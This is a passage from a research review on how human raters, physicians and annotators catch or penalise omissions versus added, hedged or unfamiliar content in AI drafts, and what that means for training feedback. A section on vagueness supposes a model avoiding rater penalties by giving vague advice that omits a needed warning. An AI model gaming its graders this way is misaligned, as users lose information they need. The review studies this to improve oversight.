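| Davies and Katsos, simpler requests | 1.19 | 0.92 |

Listeners in both later experiments penalised extra words, but they penalised missing words more. In the simpler task, they also took about half a second longer to rate an over-detailed request than a concise one, perhaps because they were looking for a reason for the extra word. Engelhardt (2013) replied in *Are listeners 'fully' Gricean?* that Davies and Katsos had credited the original team with a stronger theory than that team meant to propose. The two teams disagree mainly about what the ratings imply about how people process language, but they agree that listeners penalise too little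 detail more than too much.

These experiments measured how heavily people weigh an omission they have noticed, not how often they notice one. Anyone who sees two apples and hears "the apple" knows immediately that something is missing, so the listeners were like a rater who has already noticed that the fever warning is absent. The results therefore only appear to contradict the worry that overseers will let omissions pass and punish additions.

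The extra words weren't unfamiliar either, since everyone could see that the apple was on a towel. They were true and easy to check, but unnecessary. The omission could send the listener to the wrong apple, so it did more harm and deserved the bigger penalty.

### "Yes, but he also painted the heart"

Whether people report an omission they have noticed can depend on how they are asked. In *Pragmatic tolerance*, Katsos and Bishop (2011) had children aged five and six help a cartoon caveman learn English. In one story, a mouse picked up all the carrots and the caveman said it had picked up some of them, which was true but incomplete. In another, a dog painted a triangle and a heart, and the caveman mentioned only the triangle.

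When 20 children had to call each statement right or wrong, they rejected more than 95% of the false statements but only 29% of those that said too little, which could mean that they hadn't noticed the omissions. The researchers then told the same stories to 18 other children and let them reward the speaker, a caveman, with a small, big or huge strawberry. Sixteen of them consistently gave him the huge one for complete statements, the big one for statements that said too little and the small one for false statements. The other two mostly gave him the small one for incomplete statements. So the children in this second group had noticed the omissions, but most thought them less serious than falsehoods.

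In the right-or-wrong task, adults objected to every incomplete statement, but often without calling it wrong. When the caveman mentioned only one of several things, a third of their objections were indirect, such as "yes, but he also painted the heart". In the strawberry task, all 10 adults gave incomplete statements the middle reward.

In the right-or-wrong task, people who miss an omission give the same answer as people who notice it and forgive it. *Social Context Modulates Tolerance for Pragmatic Violations* (2019) reports that social context changed how willing people were to accept incomplete statements in yes-or-no judgements, but not in graded ones. A company that asks its annotators only whether an answer is acceptable could easily underestimate how many of them noticed a missing warning. A graded scale or a comment box would reveal more about what they noticed.

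These comparisons are all between omissions and false statements, so they have the same limitation as the studies of planted errors described earlier. The caveman never said anything that was true but hard to believe, such as that a tick bite can make you allergic to red meat, so we don't know how the children would have rated a statement like that.

### Blame for acts and omissions

The adults who gave the caveman a middle strawberry noticed the omission and chose to treat it leniently. Moral psychologists have found a similar leniency in *omission bias*, the tendency to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful failure to act. Ritov and Baron described it in 1990 in research on vaccination. *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* gives the example of parents who refuse a vaccine despite knowing that the disease is riskier, because harm from an injection they agreed to seems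 worse than harm from an illness they did nothing to prevent.

In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, participants rated how wrong offences were when committed by acting and by failing to act. Their ratings were lower for omissions than for acts, by 41% for causing an injury, 37% for cheating and 19% for littering. For an offence involving marijuana, the difference could have been due to chance. A later meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman also found this bias towards judging omissions less harshly on average, though its size varied widely.

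*Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) describes one explanation for omission bias, which is that people see someone who acts as more of a cause of the outcome, and therefore more to blame, than someone who fails to act. But *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* reports a laboratory experiment that found no such bias in people's own choices about whether to be generous.

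Omission bias differs from omission neglect, the insensitivity to missing information described earlier. Participants in omission-bias studies know about the omission because the story describes it, yet they judge it more leniently than a comparable action.

Suppose one answer about the tick bite says a rash afterwards is harmless, and another does not mention rashes. Two users develop a rash, and neither sees a doctor. A rater with omission neglect might miss the problem in the second answer. A rater with omission bias would see both problems and still mark the first answer down more. A checklist would help the first rater but not the second, who needs guidance on how many points to deduct for each mistake.

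Some of that extra severity may be justified. The answer that left out rashes would not harm a user who already knew they are a warning sign, but the false reassurance might persuade the same user not to see a doctor. To show that raters are biased, and not just responding to this difference, an experiment would have to make the two answers equally harmful across all their likely readers.

Omission bias does little to explain how raters judge true, unfamiliar claims, because mentioning a real allergy is not a harmful act. It could still matter if the rater suspects that the claim is false, since approving it would then feel like helping to spread misinformation. Marking it down might feel safer, even if users lose information they needed. This is a guess that none of these experiments tested.

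### When to expect a penalty

Uncertainty is the condition with the most direct experimental support, but it can't be enough on its own. Mueller and colleagues found that uncertainty made people associate creativity with unpleasant things. Yet the grant reviewers who knew least about a topic gave higher scores than the experts, even though they presumably felt less sure of their judgements.

People who are uncertain about an answer may mark it lower because they expect a particular one. The students who rated the shoe as less creative had just argued that problems have one correct solution, and teachers often mark against a method they have taught. The grant reviewers had no model proposal to compare with, which would explain their generosity, but so would other differences between the studies. Mueller's essay task also changed people's uncertainty as well as their belief in a single answer,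 so that belief alone may not explain the lower ratings.

Responsibility for errors could also lead people to penalise unfamiliar content, depending on which errors they answer for. Journal editors are responsible for what they publish, yet they favoured novel papers more than the reviewers did. Editors also lose something when they reject an important discovery. A rater, however, may answer only for bad content they approved, because nobody is likely to notice a true claim they marked down.

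A rater could sensibly mark down a claim they believe if approving a false claim would be more harmful than rejecting a true one. Suppose they think the allergy is 70% likely to be real, and that approving a false claim would be three times as harmful as rejecting a true one. If rejecting a true claim does one unit of harm, approving this one has an expected harm of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and rejecting it has an expected harm of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so they would do better to reject it. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, approving it would be the better choice (0.3 against 0.7).

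A single experiment could test all three conditions. Researchers would find raters who had never heard of the allergy and show them the standard answer with or without the extra line. Some raters would also get a reference answer that does not mention the allergy. The researchers could tell some raters that they will be held accountable only for approving false claims, and others that they will be held equally accountable for rejecting true ones. Asking raters how sure they are that the line is true would show whether they give lower marks when they doubt it.

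The experiment would also need unfamiliar claims that are false but sound as odd as the true ones. The researchers could then see whether a reference answer helps raters catch errors or only makes them reject more unfamiliar claims, whether true or false.

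## What human reviewers catch in AI-written drafts

Many doctors already check AI-written text as part of their job. AI systems draft replies to patients, summarise medical records and turn recorded consultations into notes, and a doctor has to correct each draft before anyone relies on it. Because researchers can plant errors in these drafts or compare a draft with the record behind it, medicine offers the most direct evidence on what human overseers catch.

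### Four flawed replies to patients

In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and edited them before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One got a drug's name wrong, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with classic signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

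Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians who reviewed the AI-written drafts, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a PcMED Project summary for clinicians. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one corrected all four.

Fox and colleagues contrast this study, mentioned earlier, with AI judges. They report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. The other published figures fit this. Five physicians caught the ketoacidosis omission, so an average of about seven must have caught each of the other errors if two thirds were missed overall. If we count the two missed emergencies as omissions and the other two errors as objective errors, physicians caught roughly 12 of 40 possible omissions and 14 of 40 possible objective errors.

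That is weak evidence against a large human asymmetry. The five-point gap has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, even if we treat every review as independent. The bigger problem is that the study had only two drafts of each type. A misspelled drug name and a missed emergency differ in many ways besides whether something is missing, and one easier draft could have reversed the result. The ketoacidosis draft also isn't a pure omission, because it pointed the family towards the wrong illness.

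The physicians also had the patient's message, so they could catch the missing warning about ketoacidosis by recognising a danger in the symptoms it described. A rater who sees the tick advice without its fever warning has no symptoms to read that might point to the omission.

We can't tell how many physicians missed an error and how many noticed it but left it in. Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 65% left the error in each draft, so at least a fifth edited the draft but still sent the error.

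### A splint that nobody applied

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, looked at errors that an AI system made by itself, whereas the previous study used errors chosen in advance. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases.

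The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found six omissions and one confabulation, or invented detail. The confabulation was a description of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it from their edited notes, and the least experienced physician left it in.

The splint figure measures what physicians correct in a draft, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure for omissions. Physicians left out the same item as the AI in 21 of 36 notes, but they wrote those notes by hand before seeing any draft, so that figure measures what they choose to include. The splint was also a single error, and the physicians had written up the same patient earlier, which probably made it stand out.

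Song and colleagues take the 21 notes as a sign that the missing items were not very important. They may be right, but the physicians and the AI could also have shared a blind spot. Either way, a physician who would have left something out is unlikely to notice that a draft lacks it.

Clinicians' notes are often incomplete. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets, which other researchers use as model answers, and found that every note differed in some important way from its consultation transcript. In the 53 notes from mock British consultations, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. If reviewers judge completeness by what they would have written themselves, their standard is already incomplete.

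### Searching for what is missing

Reviewers seem to find more omissions when someone asks them to look for gaps and gives them the source to search. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had three clinicians compare AI summaries with the hospital records or conversations they came from, and highlight important content that the summaries lacked. Even under these fairly good conditions, and with about 11 minutes spent on each summary, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without help.

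In other reviews, software flagged likely omissions for the clinicians. Their own highlights then covered 60.3% of the omissions, though with only 75 reviews in total, this improvement could be due to chance. The software's flags and the clinicians' highlights together covered 79%. An AI model had labeled which missing facts counted as omissions, so all these figures partly measure how far the clinicians agreed with its labels.

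Proofreading for missing words is easier. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in Chinese radiology reports and had 12 radiologists look for them. The planted omissions included a conclusion that left out a problem described earlier in the same report, which a careful reader can catch by comparing the two parts. Another was "fracture" in place of "no fracture". Deleting "no" leaves a false statement on the page, so in the terms used here this is a commission error.

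According to Fox and colleagues, these radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the omissions, with an average of 61.8%. Shen and colleagues report that two trainees caught 25% and 50% of critical omissions. But each trainee also caught only a third of a miscellaneous group of errors that included wrong dates and units, so they don't seem to have been especially bad at noticing missing text.

Fox and colleagues also cite MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts that each contain either one false statement or none. Two physicians judged whether each text had an error and were right 81% and 69% of the time. These scores include credit for recognising error-free texts, so they are not the share of errors the physicians caught.

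| Study | What the reviewers did | What they caught |
|---|---|---|
| Message study | 20 physicians edited replies to patients | About a quarter to a third of omissions, and about the same share of objective errors |
| Song and colleagues | 6 physicians edited discharge notes | The one confabulation, in 5 of 6 edited notes |
| Bedi and colleagues | 3 clinicians searched the source for missing content | 50.4% of omissions |
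| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists proofread reports | 42% to 92% of omitted words and phrases |
| MEDEC | 2 physicians judged whether texts contained a false statement | Correct on 81% and 69% of texts |

The rates for omissions alone run from about 25% to 92%. Because tasks vary so much, comparing an omission rate from one study with a commission rate from another can't show whether people find omissions harder to catch. Testing that requires the same people to look for both in the same material, as they did in the message study and the radiology study.

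### Disagreeing about what matters

A reviewer who doesn't correct an omission may have decided that it doesn't matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that software had found in AI summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but both did so for only 71, about half of those.

Experts can also be lenient about added content. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in radiology reports, all intended to be clinically significant. Four radiologists marked the errors they found but rated 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. A false extra finding is often harmless to the patient.

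The same test provides a rare measure of false alarms. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, the radiologists marked only three errors in total. These experts therefore objected to little sound text, but the scans were in their own specialism, so little in the reports would have been new to them.

### The errors that AI notes contain

Several audits have looked at *AI scribes*, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Most of these audits find that omissions are the most common error.

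*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from the message study, tested two commercial scribes on scripts based on 11 real appointments. Medical residents found 127 errors in the 44 resulting notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five digital scribes. On average, omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. They were also involved in nine of the 13 errors that could have caused severe harm or death. In one case, two of the scribes left out a pregnant patient's allergy to aspirin. Omissions were also the most common error when Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven products. Fox and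 colleagues put omissions at 54% to 86.3% of errors across three audits: Biro's, Anderson's, and one by Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*.

Omissions are not always the more common error. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports on a scribe that used video as well as sound to record patients' medicines. It made 36 commission errors and only 10 omissions across 2,160 pieces of information. The scribe recorded standard details such as each drug's name and strength, which may have made omissions less likely.

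How researchers look for errors also affects what they find. Anderson and colleagues graded each note against a list of key facts, which is a very good way to expose omissions. Bedi and colleagues cite earlier studies with omission rates from 3% to 47% and hallucination rates from 1% to 42%, but those studies used different tasks and ways of counting.

These audits measure errors in the drafts before review. A reviewer who caught omissions and false statements at the same rate would still leave most of the imbalance between them. The two scribes that Biro and colleagues tested made 88 omissions and 20 additions or wrong statements. If a doctor caught a third of each, roughly the rate in the message study, about 59 omissions and 13 additions or wrong statements would remain, so the finished notes would still mislead readers mainly through omissions.

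Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors may catch a smaller share of omissions, because they have to recall the appointment, perhaps after seeing several other patients. They did not test this, and the message study leaves the question open, because its physicians could read the patient's symptoms on the page.

### What physicians report

Physicians notice omissions in AI drafts, especially when someone asks about them. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians at a Californian health system assess 356 AI notes from their own appointments, usually on the same day. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. In another 9.3%, they found statements from the visit that the AI had included by accident or attributed to the wrong person.

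The survey asked each physician whether the draft left out anything they would have written themselves. This question works like the checklists described earlier. Physicians who only edit a note before signing it are not asked it.

They also rated how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected, on a scale up to 5. The ratings averaged 2.0 for omissions and 2.7 for hallucinations. Omission bias could explain the difference, but the hallucinations may really have been more dangerous, and the study has no independent measure of harm to separate the two explanations.

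In Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented in their own words on 147 AI summaries of patient records. They mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other factual errors only five times. One physician noted that a summary left out the patient's ongoing assessment for a kidney transplant. The tool used an early version of GPT-4 that could process only a few notes at once, so newer systems might leave out much less.

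These figures show that physicians can spot omissions, but not what share they catch, because nobody counted the errors they missed. If a draft contains many more omissions than inventions, physicians could report more omissions than inventions and still miss a larger share of the omissions.

Kahl and colleagues found that physicians sometimes rated a summary positively and then criticised it in the comment box. The ratings alone would not have shown those criticisms, including any about missing facts.

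### Trusting the draft

*Automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, may explain why physicians in the message study missed so much. Medical Economics reports that in a survey afterwards, 90% of them said they trusted the AI and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use. Most of the drafts were sound, and the researchers suggest that this made the physicians less vigilant.

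Physicians outside the laboratory also leave many drafts unchanged. Taylor and colleagues found no edits in 14.9% of the 960 notes for which they had editing data. Some of those drafts may have needed none, so this figure does not measure carelessness.

This report uses "omission" and "commission" to describe what a text contains, but research on automation uses them to describe what a person does. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied people using a computer aid in a simulated flight. In their terms, a person makes an omission error by failing to act when the system does not alert them to a problem, and a commission error by following the system when it is wrong.

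An "omission error" can be information missing from a draft or a reader's failure to act, and one can occur without the other. Suppose an AI note falsely records that a nurse has already checked a patient's allergies, so the doctor doesn't check them. The note contains a commission error, but the doctor's mistake is an omission. Adding up "omission errors" from studies of drafts and studies of readers would mix flaws in the text with lapses by the people reading it.

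Automation bias also counteracts any tendency to penalize unfamiliar content. A physician who trusts the AI will tend to leave a strange claim in the draft, whether it is true or false. Physicians who left in the outdated vaccine advice because they trusted the AI might just as easily have left in an unfamiliar but correct warning about red meat.

### True content that reviewers remove

None of these studies planted content that was correct but unfamiliar, so they can't show how often physicians would remove it. The closest evidence concerns true content that reviewers considered irrelevant. Biro and colleagues classified 19 of the scribes' 127 errors as passages that were technically correct but did not belong in the note. One reviewer complained that a note "harped on the steroid injections". In Kahl's study, a physician objected to a summary that listed bunions and chicken pox for a patient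 having a colonoscopy. These reviewers understood the text and didn't doubt that it was true, but they saw no use for it.

Editing can also remove content that other experts value. Song and colleagues asked three other physicians to rate the emergency notes without telling them which were AI drafts and which a physician had edited. The edited notes scored higher for conciseness (4.23 vs. 3.98 out of 5) but slightly lower for completeness (4.23 vs. 4.34) and correctness (4.38 vs. 4.45). The differences in completeness and correctness were no longer significant when the researchers counted only the first rating of each case. If those differences are real, the physicians who edited the notes probably cut some useful facts to shorten them.

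Records of real edits could include physicians deleting true claims they didn't recognise. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared 200 AI-drafted notes with the clinicians' final versions and counted 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. But they sorted the edits by subject, such as medication or symptoms, not by whether the deleted text was true, and they didn't count the errors that clinicians left in place.

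Even so, clinical notes may not be the best place to look for unfamiliar medical claims. A note mostly records what happened to one patient, and the doctor who reviews it was usually there. Such claims are more likely to appear in advice, such as the replies in the message study.

Suppose a patient writes that they woke up with hives several hours after eating steak, and the AI's draft suggests asking about tick bites and testing for alpha-gal syndrome. Many physicians in the survey by Carpenter and colleagues had never heard of the condition. One such physician might look it up, while another might assume the AI had invented it and delete the line. A study that checks only whether planted errors remain in the final message would not record that deletion as a mistake.

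## What preference annotators reward and mark down

An annotator who marks down a true line in an AI draft may change what a model tells many people, because developers train on the rating, whereas a physician who deletes that line changes one message to one patient. Researchers studying annotators have mostly measured which features of an answer go with higher or lower ratings. They have rarely recorded whether the answer lacked a particular fact or whether the annotator recognised what it contained.

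### Which errors lower a rating

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate 900 texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group checked the same texts for ten types of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by AI models. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating.

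Refusing a reasonable request lowered annotators' ratings the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting something in the request lowered them much less. Four of the ten error types had no measurable effect, but these were also the rarest, so the data were unlikely to reveal an effect even if there was one.

Missing information was not among the ten types. The closest is refusal, which leaves out the whole answer and which annotators clearly mark down. But a rater can overlook a missing fever warning far more easily than a refusal.

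Raters may have given factual errors little weight because they didn't notice them or because they didn't mind them. Some evidence suggests they didn't notice. The people who went through a checklist of errors also gave overall ratings, and these tracked almost every type of error more closely than the ratings of people who hadn't used the checklist. A checklist that doesn't mention missing information could therefore make ratings depend even more on other flaws.

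Annotators also had trouble separating one kind of error from another. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them a text that answered a different request. Annotators marked these texts as factually wrong more often, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a text's facts wrong. A rater who finds the line about red meat irrelevant might likewise tick "factually incorrect", so even a detailed error form may not reveal what the rater objected to.

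### Confident and hedged wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write either cautiously or with authority. They compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful check of 300 examples, excluding refusals.

| How the model was told to write | Marked factually wrong by crowdworkers | Marked factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
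| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Researchers found the most factual errors in the authoritative texts, where crowdworkers marked the fewest. Even if every mark the crowdworkers made was correct, they caught only about one in eleven of the errors in those texts, compared with more than half in the cautious ones. Their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

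These annotators were not very suspicious of what they read. If they accepted most false statements, they would probably also accept many true statements they didn't recognise, provided the wording was confident.

Annotators also mark down cautious wording. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public datasets of preference ratings for expressions of certainty ("I'm sure it's") and uncertainty ("maybe it's"). Annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, and they chose plain texts 9% more often than texts that expressed certainty. A reward model trained on these datasets gave answers about capital cities an average score of 4.03 when they began plainly, 0.82 when they began with certainty and −1.86 when they began with a hedge.

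Annotators may have had good reason to prefer the unhedged texts. When Zhou and colleagues had AI models answer multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of those expressing certainty. If the hedged texts in the datasets were also wrong more often, part of the apparent penalty for hedging was due to errors.

Hedging is often the honest way to introduce an unfamiliar claim. For example, a careful answer might say that a tick bite can, in rare cases, lead to an allergy to red meat. If raters mark that answer down, they may be reacting to the hedge or to the claim itself, and a model trained on their ratings could end up dropping either one.

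The same researchers ran a quiz in which people trusted claims they couldn't check. Participants saw questions about little-known capital cities and decided whether to rely on an AI system's answer or look it up later. When they saw only the answer's opening words, they relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time and chose to look up hedged ones about as often. In a version with full answers, such as "I'm certain it's Ngerulmud" for the capital of Palau, 25 new participants relied on 94% of the confident answers in the early rounds.

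Most of these people had presumably never heard of Ngerulmud, but nothing about it sounded wrong, because every country has a capital and some have unfamiliar names. A steak allergy caused by a tick bite is harder to believe. People may therefore doubt an unfamiliar claim only if it is also surprising.

### Longer answers, lists and vague claims

Annotators tend to prefer longer answers. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until the text became repetitive. Annotators also favour lists. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list or similar structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

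Long answers don't usually lose to shorter ones, so annotators can't be marking down every added statement. But they could still mark down one strange claim in a long answer. Suppose a rater adds 0.3 points for each familiar statement and takes off one point for a claim that sounds wrong. An answer with four extra familiar statements and one strange claim would still gain 0.2 points, though it would have gained 1.2 without the strange claim.

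To separate length from substance, Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature changed and the rest stayed roughly the same. Each rewrite made an answer longer without adding information, put it into a list, filled it with jargon, made it flatter the user or made it vaguer. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models.

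On average, people slightly disliked these features in isolation, while the reward models gave higher scores to answers that had them. The correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The gap suggests that annotators choose many long answers for their useful material, and that reward models learn to reward the length itself.

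Jargon shows the same split. Annotators chose the more technical answer 54.4% of the time in the training sample, but they favored jargon less when it was the only difference between the answers. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of these pairs. The earlier study of remarks about the brain suggested that technical wording might make people more likely to trust a strange claim. These results suggest that it might sway reward models more reliably than human raters.

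Vagueness may matter even more for unfamiliar content. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version lists broad benefits, such as "helps with weight" and "supports health". The reward models' preferences again differed from people's more than half the time, and the models tended to score the vaguer answers higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong.

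A model could therefore avoid a penalty for mentioning the meat allergy by vaguely advising users to "watch for any unusual reactions in the coming months". A sceptical rater would have nothing to object to, and the advice might even satisfy a checklist, but a user who got hives after dinner would be unlikely to connect them with the tick.

Hedging is different from vagueness. A hedged claim can still be specific, as in "A tick bite may cause an allergy to red meat," while vague advice such as "watch for unusual reactions" can sound confident. The 2025 experiment didn't test hedging, so it neither confirms nor overturns the penalty for hedging found earlier.

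### Giving missing information its own category

An overall rating doesn't record why an annotator preferred an answer. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had crowdworkers mark specific errors instead. The workers read a question, some reference passages and a model's answer, and looked for three kinds of problem:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
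- facts that were wrong or that the passages could not verify
- missing information

When information was missing, the crowdworkers also marked the passage sentences the answer should have used. The researchers used these reports to train a reward model for completeness. So ordinary crowdworkers can report omissions in a usable form when they are asked to and have the missing material in front of them. We can't tell how many omissions they overlooked, because nobody planted omissions or counted them independently.

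Marking the errors in one answer gave more detail than comparing four answers in pairs and took the same time, about six minutes per question. Workers also agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better.

But this form handles unfamiliar truths badly, because it puts claims that the passages can't verify in the same category as false ones. If the passages covered tweezers and fever but not the allergy, a worker who followed the instructions would mark the line about red meat as an error. This rule makes sense when the task is to answer from given passages, but in open-ended advice it would teach a model to leave out anything its graders had no source for.

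Annotators sometimes objected to useful background too. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which parts of an answer annotators would call irrelevant, then inspected 20 of its mistakes. All 20 involved background information. Annotators had accepted it in some cases and marked closely related background as irrelevant in others.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of problem, so they could vary how much each one counted. Raising the weight on relevance made answers shorter, less complete and less accurate. When they removed the relevance reward, answers grew from about 102 to 179 tokens on average, largely because the model copied from the passages. Removing the completeness reward produced concise, factual answers that left out relevant information.

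This is fairly direct evidence that a penalty on extra content can produce omissions, even when every annotator would agree that omissions are bad. It also shows that a separate reward for completeness can counteract the penalty. But that reward depends on people knowing what is missing, and these workers knew only because they had the passages.

### Research ideas before and after testing

Experts who judge research ideas often see content that is new to them and can't yet be checked. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 79 natural language processing researchers reviewed ideas in their field without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human experts' ideas (5.64 versus 4.84 out of 10).

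Novelty seemed to help an idea's overall score. The two had a correlation of 0.725, while feasibility had almost no relationship with the overall score (0.097). The grant reviewers described earlier, by contrast, scored the most novel proposals lower once the researchers adjusted for other differences. The reviewers of these ideas also disagreed a lot. When the researchers split them into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas belonged near the top or bottom 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

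Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether the ideas deserved their scores. They randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing whether a person or an AI had proposed each idea.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
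|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell much more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The AI ideas ended up slightly behind, but with only 43 projects that gap could be due to chance. The drop in scores is the firmer result because it compares each idea with itself.

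The first reviewers had therefore given new content more credit than it turned out to deserve. They had reasons to be generous that an annotator lacks. The review form included a score for novelty, which researchers generally value, and a proposal can disappoint without being false. The reviewers also knew the field well enough to understand the new ideas.

The AI system in these experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. If newer models' ideas hold up better when tested, the same generosity would be less of a mistake. AI reviewers might also give less credit for novelty than expert reviewers do. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which AI reviewers paid less attention to novelty than experts did when reviewing papers.

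### Strange claims or AI authors?

A rater who doubts the meat allergy might be reacting to the claim itself or to the fact that an AI system made it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of authorship alone. Their 505 participants rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that people should keep fearing snakes because that fear had kept people alive for generations.

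The researchers told some participants that a person had written the comments, others that an AI system had, and others that the two had worked together. They told another group nothing about the author. The comments were the same in every case.

Authorship labels made little difference to the ratings of sound comments. But participants rated fallacies 3.35 out of 5 when they thought a person had written them, compared with 2.53 when they thought an AI had and 2.40 with no label. Comments supposedly written by a person with AI assistance did as well as those by a person alone. Participants who saw either of these labels also spent about three minutes less on the task, which suggests they read less critically.

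Since the AI label and no label gave similar results, people seem to have been lenient towards human authors rather than harsh towards AI. That inference would be much weaker if most of the unlabelled group suspected that an AI system had written the comments. Nahar and colleagues also note that earlier studies of creative writing and news often found a penalty for AI involvement.

Annotators usually compare two AI-written answers, so a general distrust of AI would lower their ratings of both and couldn't explain why they preferred one. Distrust could still affect their choice if it applied mainly to claims they can't check. This experiment can't show whether it does, because the researchers chose fallacies so that participants could judge them without outside knowledge.

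Researchers could test this by showing the line about red meat to people who had never heard of the allergy, telling half of them that a doctor wrote it and half that an AI system did. They would also need to repeat the test with a familiar claim, to measure how much the label matters in general. If people marked down the unfamiliar claim equally under both labels, its unfamiliarity would be the more likely cause.

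### Asking the same annotator twice

All of these comparisons assume that an annotator's rating reflects a fairly stable opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked this by looking for annotators who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One had rated the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the AI offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

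People's ratings of how harmful a request is often shifted when the request was reworded. One dataset of such ratings contained three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. In an extreme case, one annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in the other.

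Random shifts in ratings would cancel out if enough people rated each answer, but reactions to wording would not, because many raters may respond to the same phrase in the same way. If a technical description of a reactor can hide the danger from a rater, phrasing could also make the meat allergy sound like either medicine or rumour. If an experiment tested only one wording, researchers might mistake the reaction to that sentence for a reaction to unfamiliar claims.

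The less consistent annotators also rated requests about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent ones did, and leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. This may be partly arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found no personal characteristics that would let a company screen out such annotators in advance, and they leave open whether filtering them out would produce a better reward model.

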